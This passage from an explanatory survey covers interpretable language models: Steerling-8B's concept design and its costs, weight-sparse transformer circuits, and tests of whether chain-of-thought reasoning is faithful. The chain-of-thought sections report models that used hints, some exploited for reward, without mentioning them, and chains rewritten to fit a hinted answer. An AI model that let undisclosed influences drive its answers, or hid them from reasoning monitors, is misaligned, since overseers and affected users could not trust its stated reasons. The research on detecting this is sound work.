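Under Guide Labs' validity condition, deleting a word is a valid test of its importance only if the model was trained on text with such gaps. Most language models are not, but Steerling-8B is a *diffusion language model*, which learns to fill in random tokens that have been replaced with a special "mask" token. The mask therefore gives it a learned way to represent a missing word. To generate text, the model starts with a block of 64 masks and replaces them, beginning with the ones it is most confident about.

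However, Steerling-8B's prompt explanations use *integrated gradients*, a method that changes the mask into the actual word in many small steps and adds up the effects on the score. The steps in between are mixtures, such as 40% mask and 60% "olive", which the model never saw in training, although Madsen and colleagues say that the whole path stays within what it saw. Swapping the mask and the word in a single step would satisfy that condition better.

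The link to training data is even weaker. For each passage the model writes, the system retrieves similar chunks from an index of the training text. A different model created the index, so a small network has to translate Steerling-8B's hidden states before the search. Madsen and colleagues say the results show similarity, not causation, so a retrieved chunk may have had no effect on what the model wrote.

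### The cost in accuracy

To estimate the cost of adding concepts, Madsen and colleagues trained matching models with and without them, from about 10 million to 5 billion parameters. One set predicted the next token in the usual way and the other filled in masks. They then fitted a formula for the loss $L$ of a model with $P$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens:

$$L = L_\infty + \frac{A}{P^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta}$$

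Here $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. They conclude that using concepts raises the loss by a small amount that does not change with scale.

The estimates are too uncertain to establish this. For next-token models, $L_\infty$ was 1.86 (90% confidence interval 1.52 to 1.93) without concepts and 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) with them. For mask-filling models, it was 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) without concepts and 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) with them. Madsen and colleagues don't claim that the concept models would eventually overtake the opaque ones, although the point estimates imply it. They point out that the concept machinery takes up 89% of the smallest model's parameters, so the smallest models do unusually badly and the gains from size look steeper than they are.

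The formula predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. This is fairly close, given that Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much computation as the largest concept models used to fit the formula. But this comparison does not show how well an opaque model of the same size would have done on the same data.

The team also predicted the interpretability measures, first from total computation and then from parameters and tokens separately:

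| Measure | Predicted from computation | Predicted from parameters and tokens | Actual |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Concept contribution | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Match between concepts and names (1–5) | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |

All of these measures and the concept loss improved with scale among the small models. It is unclear how long the improvement will last. The first method predicts that the concept contribution will eventually reach 1 (90% interval 0.85 to 1). The second fits the data better and predicts that the contribution will level off at 0.864 (interval 0.85 to 0.88). If the second is right, Steerling-8B has already reached the ceiling.

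Madsen and colleagues also compared Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size, each trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Llama 2 and DeepSeek 7B scored slightly less, at 48.2% and 49.3%, while the other four scored between 60.0% and 67.3%. One of these four was LLaDA, which also fills in masks and scored 61.8%. The gap was wider after training on instructions, when Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks and LLaDA, Llama 3 and OLMo 2 scored between 51.7% and 55.4%. Training with less computation may explain much of Steerling-8B's deficit, but the comparison cannot separate that effect from the effect of the concepts. All six of the other models are far behind the best ones of late 2026.

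### Failures in pretraining and later repairs

The main training run used 1.2 trillion tokens and took about 21 days. Around the midpoint, the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, began to fall, and it eventually dropped about a quarter below its peak. Madsen and colleagues blame the masking schedule, which hid about 20% of the text at the start and about 80% by the end. The schedule had looked slightly better than the alternative in small trials, but in the full run it left the model with too little visible text to learn from for much of its training. The named and unnamed concepts also began to overlap in the last third of the run. The model was weak at mathematics and programming because the training text contained little of either.

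Steering failed too. To steer the model towards a concept, a developer adds the concept's direction to the hidden state at every layer from a chosen point onwards. The team tried this with 72 random concepts and had Mistral rate the resulting text from 0 to 2, once for how clearly it expressed the concept and once for quality. They combined the average ratings using the harmonic mean, which is low if either rating is low:

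| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Steering after pretraining | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering after further training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering expressed the concept more strongly than prompting but damaged the writing. About a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the team pushed them. No one could have predicted this from the exact split of the score, because steering changes the hidden state before the split and the later layers can respond in unexpected ways. Pretraining never included such changes, so steering failed Guide Labs' own validity condition.

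A further 150 billion tokens of training fixed some of these problems. The team hid text at rates spread evenly from low to high, added more mathematics and code, and blanked out more of the residual. In four short sessions, they also added concept directions to the hidden state and rewarded the model for activating those concepts and using their high-lift words. MMLU rose from 29.8% to 46.4% and GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 14.0% to 44.4%. The concept contribution rose from 0.851 to 0.876.

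Steering improved to 1.148, still just below what prompting had achieved with the weaker pretrained model. Guide Labs had advertised concept steering as a replacement for thousands of safety training examples, but a test on 72 random concepts is far from enough to establish that. The final training on instructions raised the concept contribution again, to 0.893. It also raised the independence loss from 1.55 to 2.86, well above its level at the end of pretraining, so the named and unnamed concepts overlapped more than before, and Madsen and colleagues are not sure why.

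### Keeping the residual separate

When concepts and a residual train together, the residual may learn the task faster and leave the concepts with little to do. Barbiero and colleagues prevent this with a rule they call *isolation*. The concept part, $F(c)$, trains on its own loss as if there were no residual. The residual, $r$, then learns to correct its mistakes by minimising

$$L\big(\text{sg}[F(c)] + r,\; y\big)$$

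where "sg" stops this loss from changing $F$. Anyone can later switch off the residual and recover the model that the concepts alone would have produced. A second rule, *consistency*, requires a change in a concept to have the same effect with the residual as without it. If removing "round" lowers the concept part's score for "apple" by 0.5, it must lower the full model's score by 0.5 too.

Barbiero and colleagues tested these rules on small language models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, with 623 concepts and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens. A model with concepts and no residual had a perplexity more than ten times that of a similar opaque model. Adding a residual closed most of the gap, both in an unrestricted design and in one modelled on Steerling-8B. They report that language models built on their theory match opaque ones without compromising interpretability,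 and call the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability an artefact of model design.

Their own results make this hard to accept. If isolation works, switching off the residual leaves the same model as training with concepts alone, and that model's perplexity was more than ten times too high, so the residual must supply most of the predictive power. With isolation, a reader can measure how well the concepts predict by themselves, which Steerling-8B's concept contribution does not show. But two passages with identical concept values can still get different predictions, which violates Barbiero and colleagues' requirement that the concepts determine the output.

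Part of the difficulty is probably that the concepts Atlas finds are mostly topics. Knowing that a passage is about Mediterranean cuisine makes "olive" more likely but doesn't help much in choosing between "the" and "a". Unless the library also covers grammar and word order, unnamed concepts or a residual will have to handle them.

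## Training a language model with few connections

Steerling-8B shows how much each concept contributed to a token's score, but not how its earlier layers detected the concept. To find that out, a reader would have to trace the calculation through individual neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the results, and passes on a simple function of the total. In an ordinary, or *dense*, network, almost every weight is non-zero, so each neuron connects to thousands of others. In November 2025, a team at OpenAI reported an attempt to train language models with very few connections.

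### Superposition

Even a single neuron in a dense language model is hard to interpret because it often responds to many unrelated things. One explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by having features share neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists superposition among the core hypotheses of research on the inner workings of neural networks.

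Suppose a network has two neurons but needs to represent French, football and chemistry. It could give the topics the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To detect a topic, a later layer multiplies the neurons' values by the topic's direction, adds the results and treats any negative total as zero. A text about French sets the neurons to (1, 0), so French scores 1 and the other two topics score −0.5, which becomes 0. A text about both football and chemistry sets the neurons to (−1, 0), so those two topics score only 0.5 each. This arrangement works well if the topics rarely occur together, but the first neuron responds to all three.

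Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, measured this kind of mixing in a small language model trained on children's stories. They allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active at once, which gave most neurons a clear meaning. When they trained a smaller dense layer to imitate one of these layers, each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse ones.

Dense networks may be easier to interpret than this suggests. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a computation in an ordinary language model can be described with about as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features. But even with a short list of active neurons, a reader still has a great many connections between them to follow.

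### Keeping only the largest weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, limited the number of connections in a model. They trained transformers on Python code, and after each training step they kept only the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. With a limit of two, a neuron with weights 0.9, −0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 would keep 0.9 and −0.6. A weight set to zero can return if a later step makes it one of the largest.

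Training starts with a dense network and gradually lowers the number of weights allowed to be non-zero, usually over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is non-zero. Gao and colleagues also allowed only about a quarter of the values at each point in the calculation to be non-zero.

The model has one dense part, a table of how likely each token is to follow the one before it. A person can read any entry in the table directly, and the sparse weights don't need to store common pairs because the table already does.

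### Finding the circuit for a task

Even a sparse model is too large to read all at once, so Gao and colleagues looked for the *circuit* behind one behaviour at a time. A circuit consists of nodes, such as neurons or single entries in the hidden state, and edges, the non-zero weights that connect them.

The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing some code. In one, it has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string. Other tasks depend on whether a line belongs to a `for` loop or a `while` loop, or on how many brackets are still open.

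For each task, a pruning program learns which nodes to keep. It minimises the loss on the task plus a penalty for each node, and freezes every discarded node at its average value over the training text. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model that predicted Python code about equally well, as measured by pretraining loss. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many edges. Part of this advantage comes from using edges as the measure, because 20 neurons that read from 20 entries in a dense model have 400 edges between them, however simple the calculation is. The number of edges still matters because a reader has to trace them.

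### Closing a string

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It relies on self-attention. Each position in the text has a *key* and a *value*, and the current position has a *query*. In a simplified version with one number for each, position $j$ gets the share

$$a_j = \frac{e^{q k_j}}{\sum_i e^{q k_i}}$$

of the attention, where $q$ is the query and $k_j$ the key. The attention head outputs the average of the values, weighted by these shares.

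One neuron in an early layer of the model is positive for either kind of opening quotation mark. Another in that layer is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value, and its query is always positive at the end of the string.

Suppose the query is 1, the key is 6 at the opening mark and 0 at ten other positions, and the value is 1 for a double mark. The opening mark gets $e^6/(e^6+10)$, or 98%, of the attention, so the head outputs 0.98, which leads the model to close with a double mark. For a single mark, the value is −1 and the output is −0.98.

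The two neurons and the attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this task uses 9 of them. The other 32 may matter for other tasks, and some of the nodes respond to more than one thing in ordinary code. The circuit therefore explains well how the model closes strings in these examples, but it doesn't explain everything its parts do.

### Counting brackets

The bracket task asks whether to close a list with `]` or, if it is inside another list, with `]]`. The model marks each opening bracket, and an attention head then averages the marks over all the text so far. The head can do this because its query is almost zero, which gives every position the same share. If $b$ of the $n$ tokens are opening brackets and each mark has the value 1, the result is

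$$\text{depth signal} = \frac{b}{n}$$

A second head checks whether the signal is large enough to indicate a nested list.

Averaging is a poor way to count opening brackets because the result also depends on the length of the list. Suppose the model treats a list as nested when the average is above 0.08. After 20 tokens, a flat list with one opening bracket gives 0.05 and a nested list with two gives 0.10, so the model gets both right. If the inner list continues until there are 40 tokens, the average for the nested list falls to 0.05 and the model treats it as flat.

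Gao and colleagues predicted this error from the circuit and then found it in the unpruned model. They also got the model to close a flat list with `]]` by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list. Dense models of similar ability made the long-list error too, which suggests that they also use some kind of average.

This circuit was harder to isolate. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the simplified account leaves out other components with 1,217 more. Gao and colleagues removed some parts that seemed redundant and rescaled others to compensate. They studied three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. They could only partly explain the third, in which the model copies a variable's name to the place where the code defines the variable, then uses the name to look up its type.

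### Whether the circuits belong to the full model

Gao and colleagues tested whether their circuits were sufficient and necessary. The circuit could still perform the task when they froze everything else in the model at its average value. When they froze only the circuit, the model did much worse.

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work on simple English sentences. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, though the advantage was weaker on one of the three tasks. But pruning could also produce a circuit for a task the model did not perform. Drori invented a nonsense task in which a sentence about a man should continue with "is" and one about a woman with "when". A circuit of about 30 nodes got more than 95% of these right, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task of choosing "he" or "she".

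Some nodes also changed their meaning after pruning. One node that was positive for male names in the full model became negative for female names in the circuit. Drori then tested sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person. All the sentences used for pruning named one male and one female, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. Many of the circuits did this, and failed when both people had the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% in those cases, so it could not have relied on that shortcut.

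A reply to Drori's post suggests the cause is that, in a large network, a pruning program can find sets of deletions whose effects happen to cancel out and produce the right answer. The reply recommends letting an opponent choose which of the discarded nodes to delete, so that the circuit has to work for any choice.

Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training. Drori also set discarded nodes to zero instead of their average value, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that using averages isn't a perfect test either, and that their circuits don't fully pass a stricter one, in which irrelevant nodes can take any value they have in ordinary text. The long-list error is better evidence than a low task loss, because it was predicted for the full model on inputs the pruning program had not seen.

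### The trade-off and its limits

When Gao and colleagues made a model sparser without changing its total size, its circuits became smaller but it predicted code less well. When they made the network wider and kept the number of non-zero weights the same, its circuits became smaller and its predictions improved. A wider network has more places to put the same number of connections, so its features don't need to share neurons as much. Training on more text also improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

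Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, a tiny fraction of Steerling-8B's size. They also think more capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description, in which case better training methods would not solve the problem.

The other obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Modern chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on such blocks but only about 60 trillion of other kinds, and scattered zeros prevent a program from using the faster method efficiently. Gao and colleagues therefore say that weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to match the strongest dense ones. A forum post about the project, *the difference between activation sparsity,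 circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, calls the need to train a new model a downside that the team accepts because the resulting circuits are so clean.

### Bridges to ordinary models

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes two ways to address the inefficiency of sparse training: developing more efficient training methods or extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models. Gao and colleagues began work on the second with *bridges*, which translate between a dense model and a sparse one trained to imitate it. Before each attention or neuron layer, an encoder converts the dense model's hidden state into the sparse model's, and a decoder converts it back.

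Training penalises inaccurate translations. It also runs hybrids that start in one model and switch to the other partway through, and penalises them if their predictions differ from the dense model's. Without this second penalty, a translation could be accurate on average but lose details that affect the output.

To test the bridges, Gao and colleagues gave both models code with a double-quoted string. They changed the sparse model's quotation-mark channel to the value it would have for a single-quoted string, and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, showed a weaker effect.

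These results show that researchers can use the bridge to find a change that affects the dense model in the intended way, but not that the dense model uses the same circuit, which is difficult to establish. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained dense and sparse models with about 416 million parameters to choose steps in simple logical proofs. Sheng and Fu found that the models' circuits overlapped a lot when they compared the most important attention heads, but much less once they broke ties between heads at random. When they compared groups of connections, the overlap was low, sometimes close to chance.

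Other researchers have tried to make an existing model sparse without training a second one. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) removes attention connections from a trained model while preserving its original pretraining loss, but warns that the resulting circuits are not complete explanations. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a dense weight matrix $W$ by multiplying two sparse ones:

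$$W \approx AB$$

Each unit between $A$ and $B$ reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, which makes it easier to trace. The method was as accurate as rivals that needed over 100 times as much data, and it worked on single matrices in models with up to 27 billion parameters. However, the circuits describe the approximation rather than the original model, and small errors can build up. When Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 of the main matrices in GPT-2 Small, a much smaller model, they trained the new weights further to limit this buildup.

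### Interpreting single weights

A circuit explains what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do something else in another. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a short rule could describe when a weight matters across all of a model's usual text.

The researchers set one weight to zero, found the places where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 candidate rules as short Python functions. One rule was that the token is `import` or `from`. To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, then only where it did not. Suppose removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it where the rule applies leaves an increase of 0.0001, the rule recovers 90% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else leaves an increase of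 0.0009, those places account for 10% of the effect.

A rule passed if it recovered at least 75% of the effect and other places in the text accounted for no more than 25%. It also could not apply to more than half of the text, since a rule that always applied would recover the whole effect without explaining it. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim then tested each weight's best rule on new text. For the strictest measure, the average score over ten new samples had to pass reliably.

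They tested the sparse Python model from OpenAI, a sparse model and a dense one that Drori had trained on children's stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model. The table shows the percentage of non-zero weights that passed:

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
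| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The dense controls matter because a language model can find a plausible rule for almost anything. On the text used to write the rules, 12% of Pythia's weights seemed interpretable, but almost none passed the strictest test. The order of the four models stayed the same when other language models wrote the rules, although the percentages changed by up to 30 points.

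The rules also described some neurons in more detail. Different weights feeding into one neuron in OpenAI's model responded to numbers with one, two or three digits, though the neuron seemed simply to detect numbers.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that the great majority of the parameters in these sparse models have an explanation, but they count the zeros, which make up about 98% or 99% of the weights. A zero does show that two parts are not directly connected. The model's behaviour comes entirely from the remaining weights, and 85% or more of those failed the strictest test. Some may have failed because the rules could refer only to nearby tokens and so could not express an idea such as "this phrase refers to a person". Even a successful rule describes when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the calculation.

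## Making written reasoning determine the answer

To follow a sparse model, a reader has to trace individual weights. A language model can also write out reasoning steps in ordinary language before it answers. Researchers call this text a *chain of thought*. To get longer and more useful chains, developers of *reasoning models* use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs such as correct answers.

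A chain of thought looks like the list of reasons that a rejected loan applicant wants. But the model generates it like any other text, one likely token after another, and nothing in that process makes the steps describe the calculation inside the network. When the model gives its answer, its input includes the question as well as the chain:

$$\text{answer} = f(\text{question}, \text{chain})$$

The question can therefore affect the answer in ways the chain doesn't show. A lender's model might write that an applicant should be refused for missing three payments, when the address on the form had already determined the answer. Madsen and colleagues warn that a chain may describe a plausible reason without being tied to the computation that produced the answer.

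### Early tests

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues put hidden biases into the worked examples that came before a question, for instance by always putting the right option in the same position. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), such biases systematically changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought never mentioned them.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave a model with 175 billion parameters eight sets of multiple-choice questions, cut its chains of thought short after each sentence, and asked for an answer. On a set of algebra problems, the model's answer with the full chain differed from its answer with no chain more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, the two answers differed less than 10% of the time.

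The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's written reasoning. One problem stated that 30% of a population owned a television and that 24% of those owners had at least four. The model had correctly multiplied the two to get 7.2%. Its answer to this problem clearly depended on the written reasoning. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in that reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%.

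Two further experiments tested whether a chain could help the model without informing the reader. Replacing the chain with rows of dots gave no gain in accuracy, so the extra computing time alone did not explain the benefit. Rewording the chain hardly changed accuracy, so the benefit did not come from information hidden in the choice of words.

A chain of reasoning can affect answers without improving them. On a set of logic questions, accuracy was 42% without a chain and 43% with one, yet cutting the chain short changed the answers more than on any other set except algebra. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after writing a chain more often than one with 175 billion. On addition problems, answers also depended less on the chain when the model was larger or the sums were easier.

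The survey of interpretable language models by Gao and colleagues counts a design as intrinsically interpretable only if changing its readable part directly changes the output. Chain-of-thought reasoning can meet that standard on algebra and fail it on school science. Meeting it is also weak evidence that the reasoning determines the answer, because a model whose answer changes after an error is inserted may only be repeating the last number it reads. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that cutting off the end of a chain disturbed reasoning models less than inserting a wrong final value, which they often copied. These tests also cannot reveal an influence that was never in the chain, such as the biases Turpin studied.

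### Hints that models use but do not mention

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested whether reasoning models acknowledge hints that influence their answers. They asked each question with and without a hint that pointed to one of the options. If the model switched to the hinted option, they checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged the hint. The six kinds of hint included a flattering appeal to someone's opinion, an answer in the question's metadata, and information that the model should not have used.

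According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long chain is not evidence that the hint was disclosed. Further reinforcement learning on correct answers increased disclosure a little, then had no further effect. Models that learned during training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

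Young repeated the experiment in early 2026 with 12 open models and 498 questions. The share of hint-driven answers in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted this share better than model size did. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but in only 28.6% of their final answers, so a user who sees only the final answer would miss most of them.

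These percentages depend heavily on the method of checking. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), applied three methods to the same 10,276 answers that hints had changed. A keyword search classed 74.4% of the reasoning chains as faithful. Adding a panel of language models to judge the cases the search had missed raised this to 82.6%. A single stricter judge, Claude Sonnet 4, classed 69.7% as faithful. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by the panel method and seventh by the strict one.

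The methods measured different things. Suppose a chain notes that a professor favours option B, then argues for B entirely from chemistry. A keyword search would count this as an acknowledgement. The strict judge would not, because the chain doesn't present the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. For appeals to someone's opinion, the panel method classed 97.3% of chains as faithful and the strict judge 53.9%. So it makes little sense to compare Chen's 39% for DeepSeek-R1 with Young's 74.8%. But even the most generous method found no acknowledgement in about one case in six.

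*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain can be faithful without mentioning the hint. When the researchers let a model answer the same question many times, it mentioned a professor's hint much more often, but mentions of some other hints hardly increased. They take this as evidence that a hint can shape the reasoning in every run even if the model mentions it in only some. This is a fair defence of the steps that do appear, but it does not help an applicant who receives a single letter explaining a decision if the letter omits the deciding fact.

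### When a model needs its written steps

A language model puts each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how long a calculation it can do before it writes something down. For a longer calculation, it has to write intermediate results and read them back. Scott Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that a chain of thought therefore has to contain the working when the model can't reach the answer without writing, but may be a justification added afterwards when it can.

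Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested the argument on 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 but not the newest models. They used graduate-level science questions that each model could usually answer correctly, and added a hint pointing to a wrong option. A simple hint gave the option's letter in a metadata tag. A complex hint gave a rule for working it out, such as $(X + D) \bmod 4$, where a result of 0 means A, 1 means B and so on. With X = 23 and D = 3, the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the hint points to C.

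All 11 models followed simple hints more often than chance would explain, often without mentioning them. Dhoot and colleagues measured this by taking the share of questions on which a model followed the hint without mentioning it and subtracting the share on which it chose the same wrong option with no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for two open models to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, it fell to 5 points for GPT-5.5 and was close to zero for most of the others.

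This agrees with the argument, but most models seldom followed the complex hints, so there were few cases in which a model could have hidden its working. Dhoot and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be less likely to follow a hint when it has to reason about it openly. Claude Opus 4.8 provides better evidence, because it often followed complex hints and almost always showed the calculation. Another language model judged what counted as showing it, so Young's warning about measurement applies here too.

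Developers may also find it hard to tell in advance which tasks need written steps. Dhoot and colleagues measured this need by subtracting a model's accuracy when it had to answer at once from its accuracy with a chain of thought. For hints that involved multiplying large numbers, the difference was 44 to 56 points for GPT-5.5 but at most 12 for Opus 4.8. Such a task may be easier than it looks. One hint asked for $(381 \times 350) \bmod 4$, which can be solved without long multiplication because the remainder depends only on the last two digits of each number. Dividing 81 by 4 leaves 1 and dividing 50 by 4 leaves 2, so the answer is $1 \times 2 = 2$. A developer who assumed that a task was too hard to do without written steps could be wrong because of a shortcut like this, or because the next model is more capable.

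Models often wrote out their reasoning even when they didn't need to. For every combination of model and complex hint, the rate of following the hint without mentioning it was at most 30%, and it was no higher where written steps were unnecessary. This is reassuring about these models, but it means that much of their openness is a habit from training, which other training could change.

Dhoot and colleagues used the fully open OLMo-3 model to track how this behaviour changed during training. After training on example answers, the model did not mention the hint in 43% of the cases where it followed one. It often worked out the right answer, noted that the hint conflicted with it, and gave the hinted answer anyway, once adding "I'm not sure why". The next stage trained it to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. It then followed hints less often, but the share of those cases where it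 did not mention the hint rose to 57%, and some chains reinterpreted the question until the calculation matched the hint. A final stage of reinforcement learning made no clear difference. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a study that found a larger effect, in which rewarding only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points and left accuracy unchanged.

The argument from difficulty also applies only to influences that take a long calculation to act on. A model can defer to a professor, or mark down an applicant for living in a certain district, without such a calculation, so it doesn't have to write those reasons down.

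### Selection-inference

A designer can instead restrict what the model uses when it answers. A mild version is to split a question into subquestions. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) found that corrupting the written steps changed the answer much more often with this split than without it.

*Selection-inference* goes further by preventing the model from going directly from question to answer. Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2022) introduced it in *Selection-Inference* as a way of prompting an ordinary language model, and it more than doubled the model's performance on ten logic tasks. In *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, Creswell and Shanahan (2022) then trained a separate model for each part of the process.

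The system starts with a question and a list of statements. In one example, the question is what would best reduce air traffic congestion at a busy airport. The selection model receives the question and picks relevant statements, such as that a runway is a kind of pathway for aeroplanes and that airports have runways. It can output only the statements' labels, which prevents it from inventing facts. The inference model receives the chosen statements but not the question, and writes what follows from them, in this case that an airport runway is a kind of pathway for aeroplanes. The system adds this to the list and repeats the process. The selection model next picks the new statement and one linking more pathways to less congestion, and the inference model concludes that more runways usually mean less congestion.

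After each round, a third model checks whether the latest conclusion is enough to answer the question. If it is, the model picks the closest option using only the conclusion and the options. If the system reaches its limit of rounds first, it returns "Unknown".

Creswell and Shanahan call a chain *connected* if every selected statement comes from the original list or an earlier inference, and *valid* if each inference also follows logically from the statements selected for it. The design enforces connectedness but only encourages validity, because the inference model can still make a mistake.

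To test whether answers depended on the reasoning, researchers removed the facts from a set of true-or-false logic problems and left only the rules. A model that wrote a proof and then an answer scored 61.2%, only slightly below the 65.4% it had scored with the facts, so most of its answers must have come from something other than the proof. The basic selection-inference system fell from 78.3% to 29.5%, mainly because it returned "Unknown" for 69.7% of the problems. Almost all of its other answers were correct, so either the rules alone were enough for some problems or clues to the answer still reached the system.

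Adding a search for the most promising chains raised accuracy on the complete problems to 88.1%. On science questions with irrelevant statements mixed in, the full system scored 72.9%. A less restricted model with the same kind of search scored 76.2%, but made up facts in 40% of its proofs. For a reader who has to rely on the proof, the full system seems better despite scoring about 3 points lower.

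The selection model still reads the question, so it could in effect guess the answer first and then choose statements that lead to it. The reader sees a complete argument for the answer but not why the system chose that argument over another. Someone must also supply a list of statements that contains the answer, which Creswell and Shanahan admit is unlikely in most real settings.

### Answers computed by a program

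Another way to keep a language model from answering without using its written reasoning is to have it write the steps but not carry them out. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023), the model translates a question into a mixture of plain-language comments and code. An ordinary program, the solver, then runs the code to get the answer. Depending on the task, the solver may be a Python interpreter, a planner for a household robot, or a set of rules about family relationships, such as that a daughter's son is a grandson.

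Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) developed a similar method, PAL, at about the same time, mainly to improve accuracy. With the language model Codex, PAL solved 72.0% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 65.6% for an ordinary chain of thought. When the researchers replaced one number in each problem with a random one of up to seven digits, PAL still solved 61.2%, while the ordinary chain solved 23.1%. The chains were usually much the same as before, so most of the new errors were in arithmetic. When Codex had to write the program and also work out its result without an interpreter, it solved 23.2% of the original problems.

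Lyu and colleagues tried their method on a wider range of tasks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with Codex:

| Task | Ordinary chain of thought | Code run by a solver |
|---|---:|---:|
| School mathematics | 63.3 | 72.3 |
| Household robot plans | 86.4 | 89.3 |
| Family relationships | 48.5 | 58.9 |
| General-knowledge questions | 72.5 | 63.0 |

They conclude that faithfulness need not reduce accuracy, and that the two may even reinforce each other. That holds for tasks where the hard part is calculation. The general-knowledge questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, mostly require the right facts, which a solver cannot supply. Codex also made many errors in Datalog, the less common language it had to use for these questions. Later models are better at arithmetic and code, so the gains and losses in the table are a poor guide to what a builder would find today.

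### What running the program guarantees

One of Lyu and colleagues' examples concerns two roofers. Royce takes 40 minutes more than double Rob's time to shingle a house, and Rob takes two hours. How many minutes does Royce take? An ordinary chain of thought turned 2 × 2 + 40 into 80 + 40 and answered 120. With the solver, the model wrote this program, shown here without its comments:

```
minutes_rob = 2 * 60
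minutes_royce = minutes_rob * 2 + 40
answer = minutes_royce
```

The interpreter calculates 120 minutes for Rob, then 120 × 2 + 40 = 280 for Royce. Anyone can rerun the program and get 280. If Rob takes three hours instead, a reader can calculate 180 × 2 + 40 = 400, and the interpreter will return the same number. The code therefore meets the Guide Labs conditions of nativeness and agreement, which an ordinary chain of thought may not.

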